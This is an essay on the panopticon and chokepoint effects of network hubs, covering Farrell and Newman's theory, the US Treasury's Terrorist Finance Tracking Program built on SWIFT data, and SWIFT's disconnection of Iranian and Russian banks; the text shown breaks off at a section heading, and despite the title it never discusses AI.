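# Watching and Cutting Off: the Panopticon and Chokepoint Effects of Network Hubs, and What They Would Give an AI

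## What a network hub is, and the two kinds of power it gives

A network hub is a point that handles a large share of the money, messages, data or goods moving between other points. For example, banks in more than 200 countries send one another payment instructions through SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication), a cooperative based near Brussels.

Control of a hub gives two kinds of power over those who depend on it, because the controller can watch or block what passes through it. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) use the title phrase for the use of hubs in shared economic networks to gain information or to coerce, and they describe two effects. The *panopticon effect* is the advantage gained by observing the flows through a hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the power gained by limiting, penalising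 or denying others' use of it. Farrell and Newman had states in mind, but most hubs belong to private bodies, so it helps to distinguish the state from the *hub operator*, the firm, agency or system that runs the hub and that a state may be able to command.

### Why traffic gathers at a few points

Network theory describes a network as *nodes*, which are actors or places such as a bank or a server, and *ties*, which are the connections between them. A node's *degree* is the number of ties it has. In most large economic networks, a few nodes have very many ties and the great majority have few. If every node had roughly the same degree, no single one would matter much.

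Hubs form partly through preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many connections. In the best-known model, which the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, the chance that a newcomer links to a node is proportional to the number of ties that node already has. A node with fifty ties then gains new ones ten times as fast as a node with five, so small early leads grow into very large ones.

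Network effects also favor hubs. A messaging system is worth more to a bank the more other banks use it. A central system is also far cheaper to run. SWIFT had some 11,000 member institutions in 2016, and linking every pair directly would take about 60 million connections, while a hub needs only 11,000. Once the hub exists, even a rival with a better product has to persuade many users to switch at once, since nobody gains much by moving alone.

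In the early 1970s, First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank) was building a proprietary messaging system, and its competitors in Europe and the United States worried about depending on it. They founded SWIFT in 1973 to avoid that dependence, but SWIFT itself became a much larger hub. According to Farrell and Newman, the founders wanted cheaper, standardised messages and did not intend SWIFT to become dominant.

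The internet also became concentrated, though its early enthusiasts expected otherwise. Engineers designed it as a distributed network that could route around blockages. Yet in 2013, roughly 300 cables carried 97 percent of intercontinental traffic, and when a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. That estimate comes from a 2016 magazine article and should be treated with some caution, but traffic has clearly become more concentrated.

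Statisticians disagree about the exact shape of these unequal distributions, and Farrell and Newman set the question aside as irrelevant to their argument. That is reasonable for watching, but the force of a cut-off depends heavily on whether a hub carries 80 or 95 percent of the traffic, so the shape probably matters more than they suggest.

### The argument of 2019

Scholars of international relations already had two accounts of how economic ties create power. In one, a state with many consumers has power because it can set terms for access to them. In the other, a country has power over another that buys something essential from it and has no second supplier. Farrell and Newman argue that neither account covers the power a hub gives its controller over dealings between third parties. A state with authority over a payments hub can see or stop a transfer between two countries that hardly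 trade with it. They point out that without the hub, a state could deny access only to its own market, and its adversaries would turn to other partners.

Britain had both kinds of power before the First World War, when it was the centre of world trade finance, shipping insurance and submarine cables. British planners used this position to learn where strategic goods were going, and they drew up extensive plans to disrupt enemy economies by withholding the same services. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication, which did not need British cables.

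To use either effect, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub, meaning physical access or legal authority. It also needs domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction, such as an agency with the power to demand records or a law that lets it forbid a company to serve someone. In finance, the European Union has had the jurisdiction but lacked the institutions. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the EU's financial regulation is fragmented and it has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It could therefore exercise control over SWIFT only when its members agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, and then under American prodding. In privacy law, where its institutions are strong, the EU has used its position effectively. States that share jurisdiction over the hubs can use these effects only if they act together.

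From these conditions, Farrell and Newman predicted that the United States should be able to use both effects in financial messaging, as long as its allies agree. On the internet, it should be able to use the panopticon effect even if its allies object, but not the chokepoint effect, because American law largely left internet companies to regulate themselves and gave the government few ways to make them exclude anyone. The record up to 2019 fits these predictions. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks in 2012. The National Security Agency collected data from American technology companies through its PRISM program, but the government mostly did not tell those companies whom to cut off. Market size cannot explain the difference, since the United States had the same market in both cases.

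The paper calls this test a plausibility probe, and it covers two networks. It also acknowledges a second explanation for the internet case: successive US administrations believed that an open internet served American interests, and carved exceptions into the sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could keep operating there. An outside observer can't tell whether a government lacks a tool or doesn't want to use it. The cases are therefore better evidence that a state can have one effect without the other than that domestic institutions explain the difference.

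### Where watching and cutting off differ

To watch, a hub's controller needs a copy of the traffic, somewhere to store it, and the means to search and interpret it. The traffic continues uninterrupted. Much of the work may already be done, since banks and platforms keep searchable archives for their own purposes, and a state with access to these can learn far more than it could through its own agents. This knowledge helps the state anticipate an adversary or negotiate, but it doesn't compel anyone until someone acts on it. Cutting a target off affects it directly, but requires more of the controller, who must recognise the target's traffic, have the authority or technical access to stop it, and close every other route the target could practically use.

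A bank that loses its connection knows within hours, but a bank whose messages someone copies may never find out. The word "panopticon" is misleading here because its older meaning depends on people knowing that they may be watched. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher, designed the Panopticon in the 1780s as a ring of prison cells around a central inspection tower. The inspector could see into every cell, but the prisoners could not see him, so each had to assume that he might be under observation at any moment. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault made the building a model of modern power in general, arguing that people who know they may be watched end up policing themselves. Farrell and Newman borrow only the architecture, in which a few central actors can readily observe many others. The effect they describe doesn't require the target to know about the surveillance, and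 it usually works better when the target doesn't, since an adversary who suspects nothing keeps talking.

**What share of the flows the hub must carry.** Let *s* be that share. The controller can observe *s* of the flows, half of them at *s* = 0.5 and nine-tenths at *s* = 0.9. Even a modest share goes a long way if the watcher needs to catch a target only once. Suppose each message takes its route independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* messages crosses the hub is then 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, which for *s* = 0.1 and twenty messages comes to 88 percent. (Real traffic tends to follow fixed routes, so a hub of this size would in practice see some people constantly and others never.)

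The cost of exclusion depends on the *outside option*, the best alternative left to someone who is cut off. Economists commonly model this with a constant elasticity of substitution, *e*, which measures how readily buyers switch: if one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, purchases shift between them by about *e* percent. The cost of a basket of inputs bought at prices *p* is then

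P = (Σ a·p^(1−e))^(1/(1−e)),

where the weights *a* stand for the importance of each supplier. Suppliers that receive a share *s* of the spending account for the same share of the sum inside the brackets. If they withdraw, the sum shrinks to 1 − *s* of its former size, and for any *e* above 1 the cost of the basket rises by the factor (1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e*−1)).

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same expression in a model of how a dominant country coerces others. Drawing on earlier estimates, it sets the elasticity at 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods and all other services. The table gives the factor for those two values and for two round numbers.

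| Share of flows, *s* | Flows the controller can observe | Cost factor, *e* = 6 (goods) | *e* = 5 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 1.78 (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.15 | 1.19 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.58 | 1.78 | 10 | 19 |

The amount a watcher sees grows in proportion to the hub's share of traffic. The harm from being cut off is small at low shares and rises steeply as the share approaches 100 percent, much more steeply where substitutes are poor. With *e* = 5, being cut off from a hub that carries half the traffic raises costs by 19 percent, and being cut off from one that carries nine-tenths raises them by 78 percent. With *e* = 2, where substitutes are poorer, costs are multiplied by 2 and by 10 in the same two cases.

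In the model of Clayton and colleagues, however, these factors apply only to the basket of foreign suppliers, and the target can also fall back on domestic ones. For example, a country might spend 5 percent of its input budget on financial services and buy a fifth of those abroad. Under the model's main calibration, losing suppliers who hold 90 percent of the foreign basket would make foreign financial services 19 times as expensive. Financial services as a whole would become about twice as expensive, the price of all inputs together would rise by some 3.4 percent, and profits would fall by roughly 13 percent. This loss of profit is the measure of the dominant country's power in the model, because the target would rather be cut off than accept demands that cost it more.

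If the coercing side holds 80 percent of the foreign basket instead of 90, the loss of profits in the same example is about 9 percent, so losing ten points of market share removes about a third of the leverage. Clayton and colleagues call this loss of power "enormous", which seems a little strong on these numbers, but they rightly conclude that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market can considerably weaken coercion against a small or medium-sized economy. They also find that the United States and its allies together often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services, which helps explain why financial sanctions are such a favoured tool.

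The model probably understates the harm of being cut off from a hub. It describes the medium run, after the target has rearranged its purchases as best it can, and the damage would be worse in the first weeks. It also uses shares of spending, but a small rival network may be less useful than its share suggests if the people the target needs to pay are not on it. However, governments can reduce the harm by building up substitutes before a cut-off.

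A watcher can copy messages for years without weakening the effect, so long as nobody finds out. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor, released NSA documents in 2013, the United States restricted some of its own collection and came under pressure that led it to give up formal oversight of the internet's domain-name system. Each cut-off, however, alerts the target, and everyone in a similar position, to the harm that dependence may bring. Vladimir Putin responded to Western sanctions in 2014 by saying that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". When Washington barred the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from American suppliers, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips generally.

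In the simplest version of the model by Clayton and colleagues, this reaction leads to complete decoupling. Every country expects coercion, so it subsidises its own financial services and shuts out the dominant country's. All of them end up poorer than they would have been with no dominant power and no defences against one. The dominant country does better if it can commit in advance to demanding less, because others then stay in its network and keep depending on it. Clayton and colleagues call the result stark, and real countries have not decoupled nearly this much. But the model gives a reason why the holder of a chokepoint might use it rarely, and that reason does not apply to watching that stays secret.

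**How the target can respond.** People who learn that a hub is under observation can encrypt what they send, use another channel, or say less. Encryption doesn't help against a cut-off, because an operator can block a message it cannot read. A target can instead find a second supplier or develop a domestic substitute. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) notes that targets weaken a threat beforehand by changing what they produce, and afterwards by finding someone else to deal with. Its example of a strong threat is denying China the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML, which have no close substitute. *Hosting is not capturing* (Bartha, 2026), a study of Hungary's bet on foreign-owned battery plants, points out that concentrated supply is usually efficient, so a country that diversifies has to pay for spare capacity, and that whoever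 holds the hub has an interest in obstructing the attempt.

Resistance is also harder for a company than for a government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, consider a dominant power that wants a country's firms to drop a technology, such as Huawei's network equipment, that works better the more firms adopt it. Each threatened firm weighs only its own loss from giving in, but when it gives in, the technology becomes less useful to the other firms, which then have less reason to hold out. A government would take that effect into account, which would make it less willing to concede. The dominant power may still prefer to pressure the government if its threat hurts one industry but it wants to change the behaviour of another, because a government can weigh one industry's losses against the other's.

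### Objections to the theory

The oldest objection predates the theory. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence shaped the field from the 1970s, accepted that the United States looked like a hub but expected several hubs to coexist and the imbalances to shrink as others filled the gaps between them. Farrell and Newman reply that networks tend to become more concentrated as they grow, and that finance and the internet bear this out. The figures from Clayton and colleagues support Farrell and Newman on finance, but the near-total shares belong to the United States and its allies combined, so American power to cut others off from finance depends a good deal on other governments' cooperation.

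Another criticism is that the idea has been applied to cases it does not fit. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the introduction to a 2021 volume he edited with Farrell and Newman, Drezner warns that, judging by public commentary, "anything and everything has been weaponized". He finds mixed results outside finance and data. Russia had uneven success using gas pipelines to win concessions from its neighbours. Fears that China would exploit its place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic proved exaggerated. China appeared to get its way when it withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, but this weakened its hold in the longer term.

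Farrell and Newman do set limits of this kind in the original article. They exclude markets such as oil, which have many sellers and no single point of control, and they expect little leverage over countries that are not well integrated into the world economy. So the warning applies more to people who use the theory than to Farrell and Newman themselves. Drezner also explains why anyone joins a network that leaves them open to coercion, which the article does not. Private firms and nonprofits built the financial and data networks, and for a long time nobody, including the United States, saw how they could be used. Pipelines had governments visibly behind them from the start, so potential customers were warier.

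His third doubt is about results. The Trump administration's sanctions threatened to bankrupt ZTE and the Russian aluminium company Rusal, which the administration had neither foreseen nor intended, and Drezner judges that its coercion achieved very little overall. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts who will be able to use a hub but not whether the target will give in. It does mean that evidence of a cut-off's power is not evidence that it succeeded. Drezner and the 2019 article both warn that overuse drives others away from the hub, and the article ends by warning that European allies, who could plausibly build alternatives, might one day decide to do so.

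By 2025 Farrell and Newman thought the more pressing change was that other powers had chokepoints of their own, against which the United States had to defend itself. Their Foreign Affairs cover story, *The Weaponized World Economy*, describes the framework deal with China that Washington announced that June as the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence. On their account, the United States had used chokepoints in finance, information and technology unilaterally for over two decades before that. The 2019 article did not credit anyone but Washington and its allies with this much power, and the new claim is in tension with Drezner's finding, four years before the cover story, that China had rarely exploited its leverage successfully. Formal theory does not yet cover this situation. The model by Clayton and colleagues has a single dominant country, and they list the case of several,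 each able to cut off the others, as an open problem.

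## Reading the world's bank messages: the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program is the US Treasury's system for searching copies of the payment messages that banks send through SWIFT. It began shortly after the attacks of September 2001 and ran in secret for almost five years. It is now one of the best publicly documented uses of the panopticon effect, because the European Union supplies part of the data and publishes periodic reviews of how the Treasury uses it.

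### What a payment message contains

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks and keeps copies for a while, but it doesn't hold or move money. When a customer of a bank in Lyon pays a supplier in Karachi, the Lyon bank sends a SWIFT message asking another bank to make the payment. The banks transfer the money by adjusting the accounts they hold with one another or with a central bank.

The instruction has to include everything the receiving bank needs. An MT103, the format banks used for decades, contains a reference number, the date, currency and amount, the names and account numbers of payer and payee, usually their addresses, the banks along the route, and often a line of free text such as an invoice number. Almost all of this is metadata (who paid whom, when, from where and how much), so anyone with a payment's metadata has nearly the whole message. Each item is in a fixed field,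 which makes the messages easy to search.

A single bank sees only its own customers' payments. With an archive of messages between thousands of banks, an investigator who has one account number can find the accounts that paid into it, and then the accounts that paid into those. After an attack, investigators can also look up a name that meant nothing to them before and find payments from years earlier. The details are fairly reliable because banks check their customers' identities and a payment with the wrong account number usually doesn't arrive.

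### From refusal to treaty

Farrell and Newman trace official interest in this archive to 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked SWIFT for help. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier, much like a telephone company, and that the authorities should ask the banks instead. The Task Force could not force SWIFT to help.

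After September 2001, the US Treasury served SWIFT with administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. SWIFT at that time stored its messages at two identical centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so that it could keep working if either failed. Messages about a payment between two European banks were therefore also stored in Virginia, which gave the United States jurisdiction over a great deal of traffic that otherwise had nothing to do with it.

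American newspapers disclosed the program in June 2006. Later that year, the Belgian privacy commission and the joint working party of the EU's data-protection authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European privacy law. SWIFT then redesigned its network. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the new design took effect on 1 January 2010 and split processing into European and American zones. SWIFT stopped copying the European zone's messages to Virginia, and the Treasury lost access to them.

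Washington needed the EU's consent to get it back. European governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements. Parliament's leaders asked the governments to suspend the agreement, according to *EU-US bank data transfers* (2010), a statement by Parliament's Greens/EFA group, and Parliament voted it down in February 2010. By 25 March the Commission was seeking a mandate for new talks, EUbusiness reported in *New EU-US negotiations on bank data transfers on the cards* (2010). Parliament accepted a revised text on 8 July, and the agreement took effect on 1 August.

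Exposure therefore limited how freely the Treasury could search the messages, but it interrupted access for no more than a few months. Banks stayed with SWIFT after the disclosure because they had no comparable network to join. The pressure came from regulators and legislators, who wanted conditions on the searches more than an end to them.

### How a search works

About once a month, the Treasury sends SWIFT a request for four weeks of messages, with a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. The request selects messages by type and region rather than by person, so it brings in data on many people who are not suspected of anything. The Treasury receives 17 percent of SWIFT's message types, but no data on payments made within the Single Euro Payments Area, the scheme that handles ordinary euro transfers in Europe.

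Europol checks that the request meets the agreement's terms, above all that the Treasury has tailored it "as narrowly as possible". The requests in the latest published review period (December 2018 to November 2021) averaged 136 pages, and Europol took about two days to check each one. Once Europol approves a request, SWIFT must hand over the data, which the Treasury stores on a system not connected to any other database.

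The software will not search this store until the analyst enters existing evidence that links the target to terrorism or its financing. The analyst then searches for something specific, such as a name or an account number. The system aborts any search that might return more than 10,000 results. The agreement also bans data mining and automated profiling, so analysts may not use the system to find suspicious patterns among people they have never heard of.

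Overseers appointed by SWIFT and by the European Commission watch the searches and can stop them. In the same period they reviewed all 29,807 searches, asked questions about 697 and blocked 114. About half of the blocked searches contained terms that were too broad, a misspelt name, or two swapped digits in an account number. The overseers blocked the rest because they thought the target was too remote from terrorism.

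Analysts open the promising results, most of them for only a few seconds. If a transaction is relevant to an investigation, they summarise it as a *lead*, which the Treasury may send to another agency on request or on its own initiative. The Treasury sends leads to Europe on paper. European authorities have asked for a digital format, which would save them a lot of work, but the Treasury says its security rules don't allow it.

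Within five years of receiving a message, the Treasury must delete it unless an analyst has opened it. SWIFT kept messages for only 124 days when the program came to light, so the Treasury can search payments that SWIFT no longer has. The Treasury may keep messages that an analyst has opened for as long as a specific investigation needs them. The European Commission's reviewers got no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes the ones an analyst glanced at and closed, although it was developing software to put these back under the five-year limit.

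The work also depends heavily on analysts in secure rooms to search the archive. When the Treasury required staff to work from home in 2020, the number of searches fell 54 percent below the 2019 level.

### What the figures count

The program produced 70,991 leads in 2016–2018, according to Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking*, and 58,729 in the next three years. The Treasury defines a lead as the summary of one financial transaction found in a search and relevant to a counter-terrorism investigation, so a suspect who received 200 relevant transfers could account for 200 leads. One report that the Treasury sent to Europol contained 507 leads.

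The next table covers only replies to European requests, for which the European Commission gives comparable figures. The number of leads in the first row is the cumulative total minus the leads from the later periods.

| Period | European requests | Leads in the replies | Leads per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2010 – Dec 2015 | 371 | about 13,900 | 38 |
| Jan 2016 – Nov 2018 | 402 | 70,439 | 175 |
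| Dec 2018 – Nov 2021 | 508 | 47,845 | 94 |

Requests per month more than doubled between the first period and the last, while leads rose steeply and then fell by a third. The number of leads evidently depends heavily on how many payments a few targets made. The number of requests is probably a better measure of how much investigators want the data, although making a request takes a European police force little effort.

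Many searches find nothing. Of the 508 requests in the last period, the Treasury could not process 44 without better evidence of a link to terrorism, and another 202 produced no results. A lack of results can be informative, since it may mean the target avoids banks. The other 262 requests produced all 47,845 leads, an average of 183 each.

The agreement also allows authorities to use the information "for lead purposes only", so investigators have to obtain the same facts again, through a court order or a request to the bank, before a prosecutor can present them at a trial. The Treasury says it does not and could not track where this happens, so nobody knows how many convictions began with the program. In three years, it received European feedback reporting significant leads on just 15 of its replies. Many of the others may have been useful too, but the recipients did not say so.

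### Investigations credited to the data

After a gunman's attack in Vienna, the Treasury gave Europol and the Austrian police 237 leads as they looked for people connected to him. Agence Europe also reports that the data contributed to investigations of the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. The program is useful in such cases because the police have a name and need to know quickly who else was involved, and the relevant payments may have passed through banks in several countries.

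In 2021, authorities began investigating ten non-profit organisations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg that they suspected of financing groups such as Hamas. The Treasury supplied 502 leads connecting payments described as humanitarian to entities in Britain, Turkey and Lebanon. The data helped investigators develop their suspicions, but the investigation was still open when the European Commission published its account, and it had not yet confirmed those suspicions.

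In France, investigators uncovered a network that bought anonymous prepaid coupons at tobacconists and converted them into cryptocurrency to fund activities related to al-Qaeda. They made 29 arrests, the most in any of the published examples. But the money mostly travelled outside the banks, and the Commission does not explain what the SWIFT data contributed.

None of the European examples published for 2019–2021 describes a particular planned attack that the data helped to stop. They concern fundraising networks or the aftermath of violence. The Treasury showed the reviewers ten further cases in classified form, and the best ones may well be among them. On the public record, though, the program looks like a good tool for mapping the associates of someone already under suspicion, and there is much less to show that it gives warning. That is roughly what one would expect from the ban on pattern-searching,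 because an analyst has to have a suspect before starting. (The Treasury also uses the data in compiling its terrorism sanctions lists.)

### The dispute over its value

Supporters of the program can cite reviews in both Europe and the United States. The Commission regards it as a key source of timely and accurate information about terrorist financing, and Europol uses it in every terrorist incident where it provides support. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded in 2020 that the program was valuable and protected privacy appropriately. But the board also made four recommendations, including improving the written guidance for analysts.

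The people who judge the program's value mostly depend on those who run it. The Treasury chooses the examples. The EU's reviewers work under non-disclosure agreements and do not consider it their task to judge the agreement politically. No one has published a comparison with what investigators would have found by asking the banks directly, which would be the most useful figure. Greens/EFA complained in *EU-US SWIFT bank data agreement* that European governments had given no proof that the fight against terrorism needed the data. The case studies published since then partly answer that complaint, but they cover only selected successes.

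The reviews are better evidence on compliance, though still limited. For the latest one, the EU team examined 20 searches in detail and found nothing wrong. If those 20 were a random sample, that result would be consistent with faults in up to 14 percent of searches, at 95 percent confidence. It is much more reassuring that the overseers check every search, and they found something to block in 0.38 percent of cases.

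Data-protection authorities have concentrated on the stage before any search. They consider copying the records of people under no suspicion an intrusion, even if no analyst ever opens them. In 2011 the body through which national authorities then supervised Europol found that Europol had approved the Treasury's first requests even though they were too abstract for it to judge whether they were necessary. The requests later became far more detailed, but by 2022 Europol had still never found one that failed to meet the agreement's terms. Almost half of all leads now go to Europol, which makes it an odd choice to check the requests. The European Commission accepts Europol's performance but stresses that Europol must keep its cooperation with the Treasury separate from its checking of requests.

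Someone whose payments are in the archive has little chance of finding out. A person can ask, through a national data-protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights under the agreement, but not whether SWIFT handed over their data. The Treasury received no such requests in the three years covered by the latest review. It also keeps the volume of messages secret, arguing that detailed figures would show terrorists which kinds of message and regions to avoid. The concern is reasonable, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from weighing the number of people affected against the results.

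The agreement faced its sharpest political challenge in 2013, after the Snowden documents led to reports that the National Security Agency had been intercepting SWIFT's traffic outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green member, argued in Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal* that the interception made "a mockery" of it. The agreement survived, after the United States gave assurances that it was collecting data from SWIFT in the EU only as the agreement allowed.

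The Treasury confirmed those assurances for the 2022 review. The European Commission describes them as covering all departments and agencies of the US government, but the Treasury's written answer gives a general yes and then details only its own conduct. Both versions also refer to collecting messages from SWIFT, which might not cover an agency that intercepted them in transit. The safeguards apply to the Treasury's access to the data, and Europe has no comparable way to check whether another agency has separate access.

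### The program in 2025 and 2026

The agreement appears to remain in force. It renews automatically each year unless one side withdraws, and a recent Atlantic Council brief on border security lists it among existing EU-US information-sharing arrangements. It is less clear whether the joint reviews have continued. The report on the sixth was published in November 2022. The next was due at the beginning of 2024, but no report on a seventh seems to be publicly available, so the detailed figures stop at November 2021.

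Relations over data have meanwhile worsened. In *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, Scott (2026) describes a challenge before the EU's highest court to the Data Privacy Framework, which governs commercial transfers of personal data to the United States. The bank-data agreement is a separate treaty and would remain in force if the court struck down the framework. But the challengers' main argument, that American law doesn't protect Europeans well enough from American agencies, would also apply to the bank-data agreement.

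The EU has discussed building its own system for as long as the agreement has existed. In 2010 Parliament obtained a promise of a plan for extracting the data on European soil, which was meant to make bulk transfers to Washington unnecessary. The Commission set out options the following year, as Finextra reported in *EC sets out terrorist financing tracking plan*. The Commission's more modest 2016 action plan, as summarised by EUbusiness, proposed to look at a complementary system that might cover payments within the EU, which the American program misses.

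The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2025), a strategy for internal security, again promised to explore whether an EU-wide system was feasible. In February 2026 the Commission presented a counter-terrorism agenda that, according to eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda*, proposes a future EU Financial Data Retrieval System. The long delay is probably due partly to the American program itself, since European police forces already receive its leads without paying for the archive or the analysts. A European replacement would need its own archive and analysts.

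## Cutting banks off from SWIFT: Iran and Russia

The best-known uses of the chokepoint effect are SWIFT's disconnections of Iranian and Russian banks. When SWIFT disconnects a bank, it stops carrying that bank's messages. It disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012, on the European Union's orders, and again in 2018, when the United States wanted it to but the EU did not. It has disconnected Russian banks in batches since March 2022.

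### Messages and dollars

A disconnected bank loses the standard way of telling a foreign bank to pay someone. According to EconoFact, this freezes the bank's dealings abroad, at least for a time, making it hard to collect payment for exports or provide short-term credit for imports. O'Toole, a sanctions specialist interviewed by The Moscow Times (2021), expected a big impact if Russia were disconnected, but pointed out that its banks could still message American ones by telex.

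The money itself moves through *correspondent banks*, which hold accounts for other banks and make payments on their behalf. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago gives the example of a Belarusian fertilizer producer that invoices a customer in Azerbaijan in dollars. The Azerbaijani bank has a dollar account at JPMorgan Chase, and the Belarusian bank has one at Citibank. JPMorgan debits the Azerbaijani bank's account, Citibank credits the Belarusian bank's account, and the two American banks settle with each other at the Federal Reserve. If the United States sanctions the Belarusian bank, Citibank will probably end the relationship. Unless the producer changes banks or invoices in yuan or roubles, its bank must then find a chain of intermediaries outside the United States, each of which adds compliance checks and might fail before passing the money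 on.

Losing dollar clearing is therefore often worse for a bank than losing SWIFT. A bank with a dollar account but no SWIFT connection can look for another way to send instructions, but a bank without an account has nowhere to receive the dollars, even if it has SWIFT. The dollar network is also more concentrated than the euro and yuan networks. Its ten most central banks account for 77 percent of its total PageRank, a measure of how likely a random walk through the network is to land on a given bank, compared with about half for the top ten in each of the other two.

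### Iran: disconnected, reconnected and disconnected again

Iran had lost most of its access to dollar clearing by the end of 2008, when the US Treasury revoked an exemption for payments that only passed through American banks, but it kept its connection to SWIFT. In January 2012 an American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, began a public campaign for SWIFT to expel Iranian banks, and on 2 February the Senate Banking Committee approved a bill that threatened sanctions against SWIFT itself. SWIFT wanted a legal order from Europe before it acted. On 15 March the EU's governments prohibited financial messaging services to the Iranian banks on their sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected those banks two days later. SWIFT's chief executive called the step extraordinary and unprecedented.

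Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. The American government estimated its oil revenue at $95 billion in 2011 and $69 billion in 2012. Much of this decline would have happened without the disconnection from SWIFT. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and Washington threatened penalties against foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, unless the banks' home countries cut their oil purchases from Iran. From early 2013, American rules also pushed the remaining buyers to hold Iran's earnings in local accounts, which Iran could spend mainly on local goods. Iran resorted to barter and to gold bought through Turkey. Because these measures overlapped, we can't tell from the national figures how much of the loss was due to the disconnection.

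Iran won reconnection to SWIFT as one of the concessions in the nuclear agreement of July 2015, and its banks began rejoining early the next year. This was close to an experiment, because Iran regained messaging but not dollar clearing. Oil exports recovered quickly, but the large European banks mostly stayed away. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay $8.9 billion for handling dollar payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and other banks did not want to take the same risk. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that the agreement had so far done almost nothing to restore the country's banking links.

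Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Farrell and Newman note that many of the restored sanctions applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman". In November SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks, including the central bank. No European law required this, and the EU had just extended a statute that forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT called its decision regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system.

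The episode weakens Farrell and Newman's condition that the United States needs its allies' agreement to use the chokepoint effect in financial messaging. In 2018 its allies disagreed, and it succeeded anyway. The banks that own SWIFT need access to dollars, so they presumably feared an American threat more than a European statute.

### Russia: from a threat to a hundred banks

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, some Western politicians called for cutting Russia off from SWIFT. The EU instead barred Russia's largest state banks from raising money on European capital markets. Russia responded to the threat by building its own messaging system, SPFS (the System for Transfer of Financial Messages), and a domestic card network called Mir. China opened CIPS, its system for cross-border payments in yuan, in 2015. According to Asia Times, SPFS was meant to keep banks in contact with one another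 under pressure. It could do that inside Russia, but it couldn't connect Russian banks to foreign banks that hadn't joined.

The EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March 2022, less than three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and three more from 14 June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. Jiao and Wei calculate in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that these ten banks had handled about a third of Russian exports and a quarter of imports by value in 2016. Gazprombank, which took Europe's payments for gas, was still connected in July 2026, when EU officials explained that some legitimate trade channels had to remain open, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU imposes sanctions on 33 Russian banks with SWIFT ban*.

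The EU added no more banks for over two years, then began adding them quickly. The figures for 2025 come from Kommersant's *Еврокомиссия предложила отключить от SWIFT еще 22 российских банка* and *19th package of sanctions against Russia*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

| EU measure | Russian banks added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 7 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 3 | 10 |
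| 16th package, February 2025 | 13 | 23 |
| 18th package, July 2025 | 22 | 45 |
| 19th package, October 2025 | 5 | 50 |
| 20th package, April 2026 | 20 | 70 |
| 21st package, July 2026 | 33 | 103 |

The recent packages forbid EU firms to do any business with the listed banks and, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, also prohibit financial messaging. The July 2026 list included large regional banks and institutions that had absorbed banks already under sanctions. A predictable problem with disconnecting a country a few banks at a time is that customers can move to one that is still connected.

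In November 2026 the Commission proposed disconnecting about 60 more banks. The proposal was still pending at the start of December, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). An undated EEAS announcement, *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (2026), gives the number as nearly 50, which may be the number that governments eventually adopted.

### How much of the damage comes from disconnection

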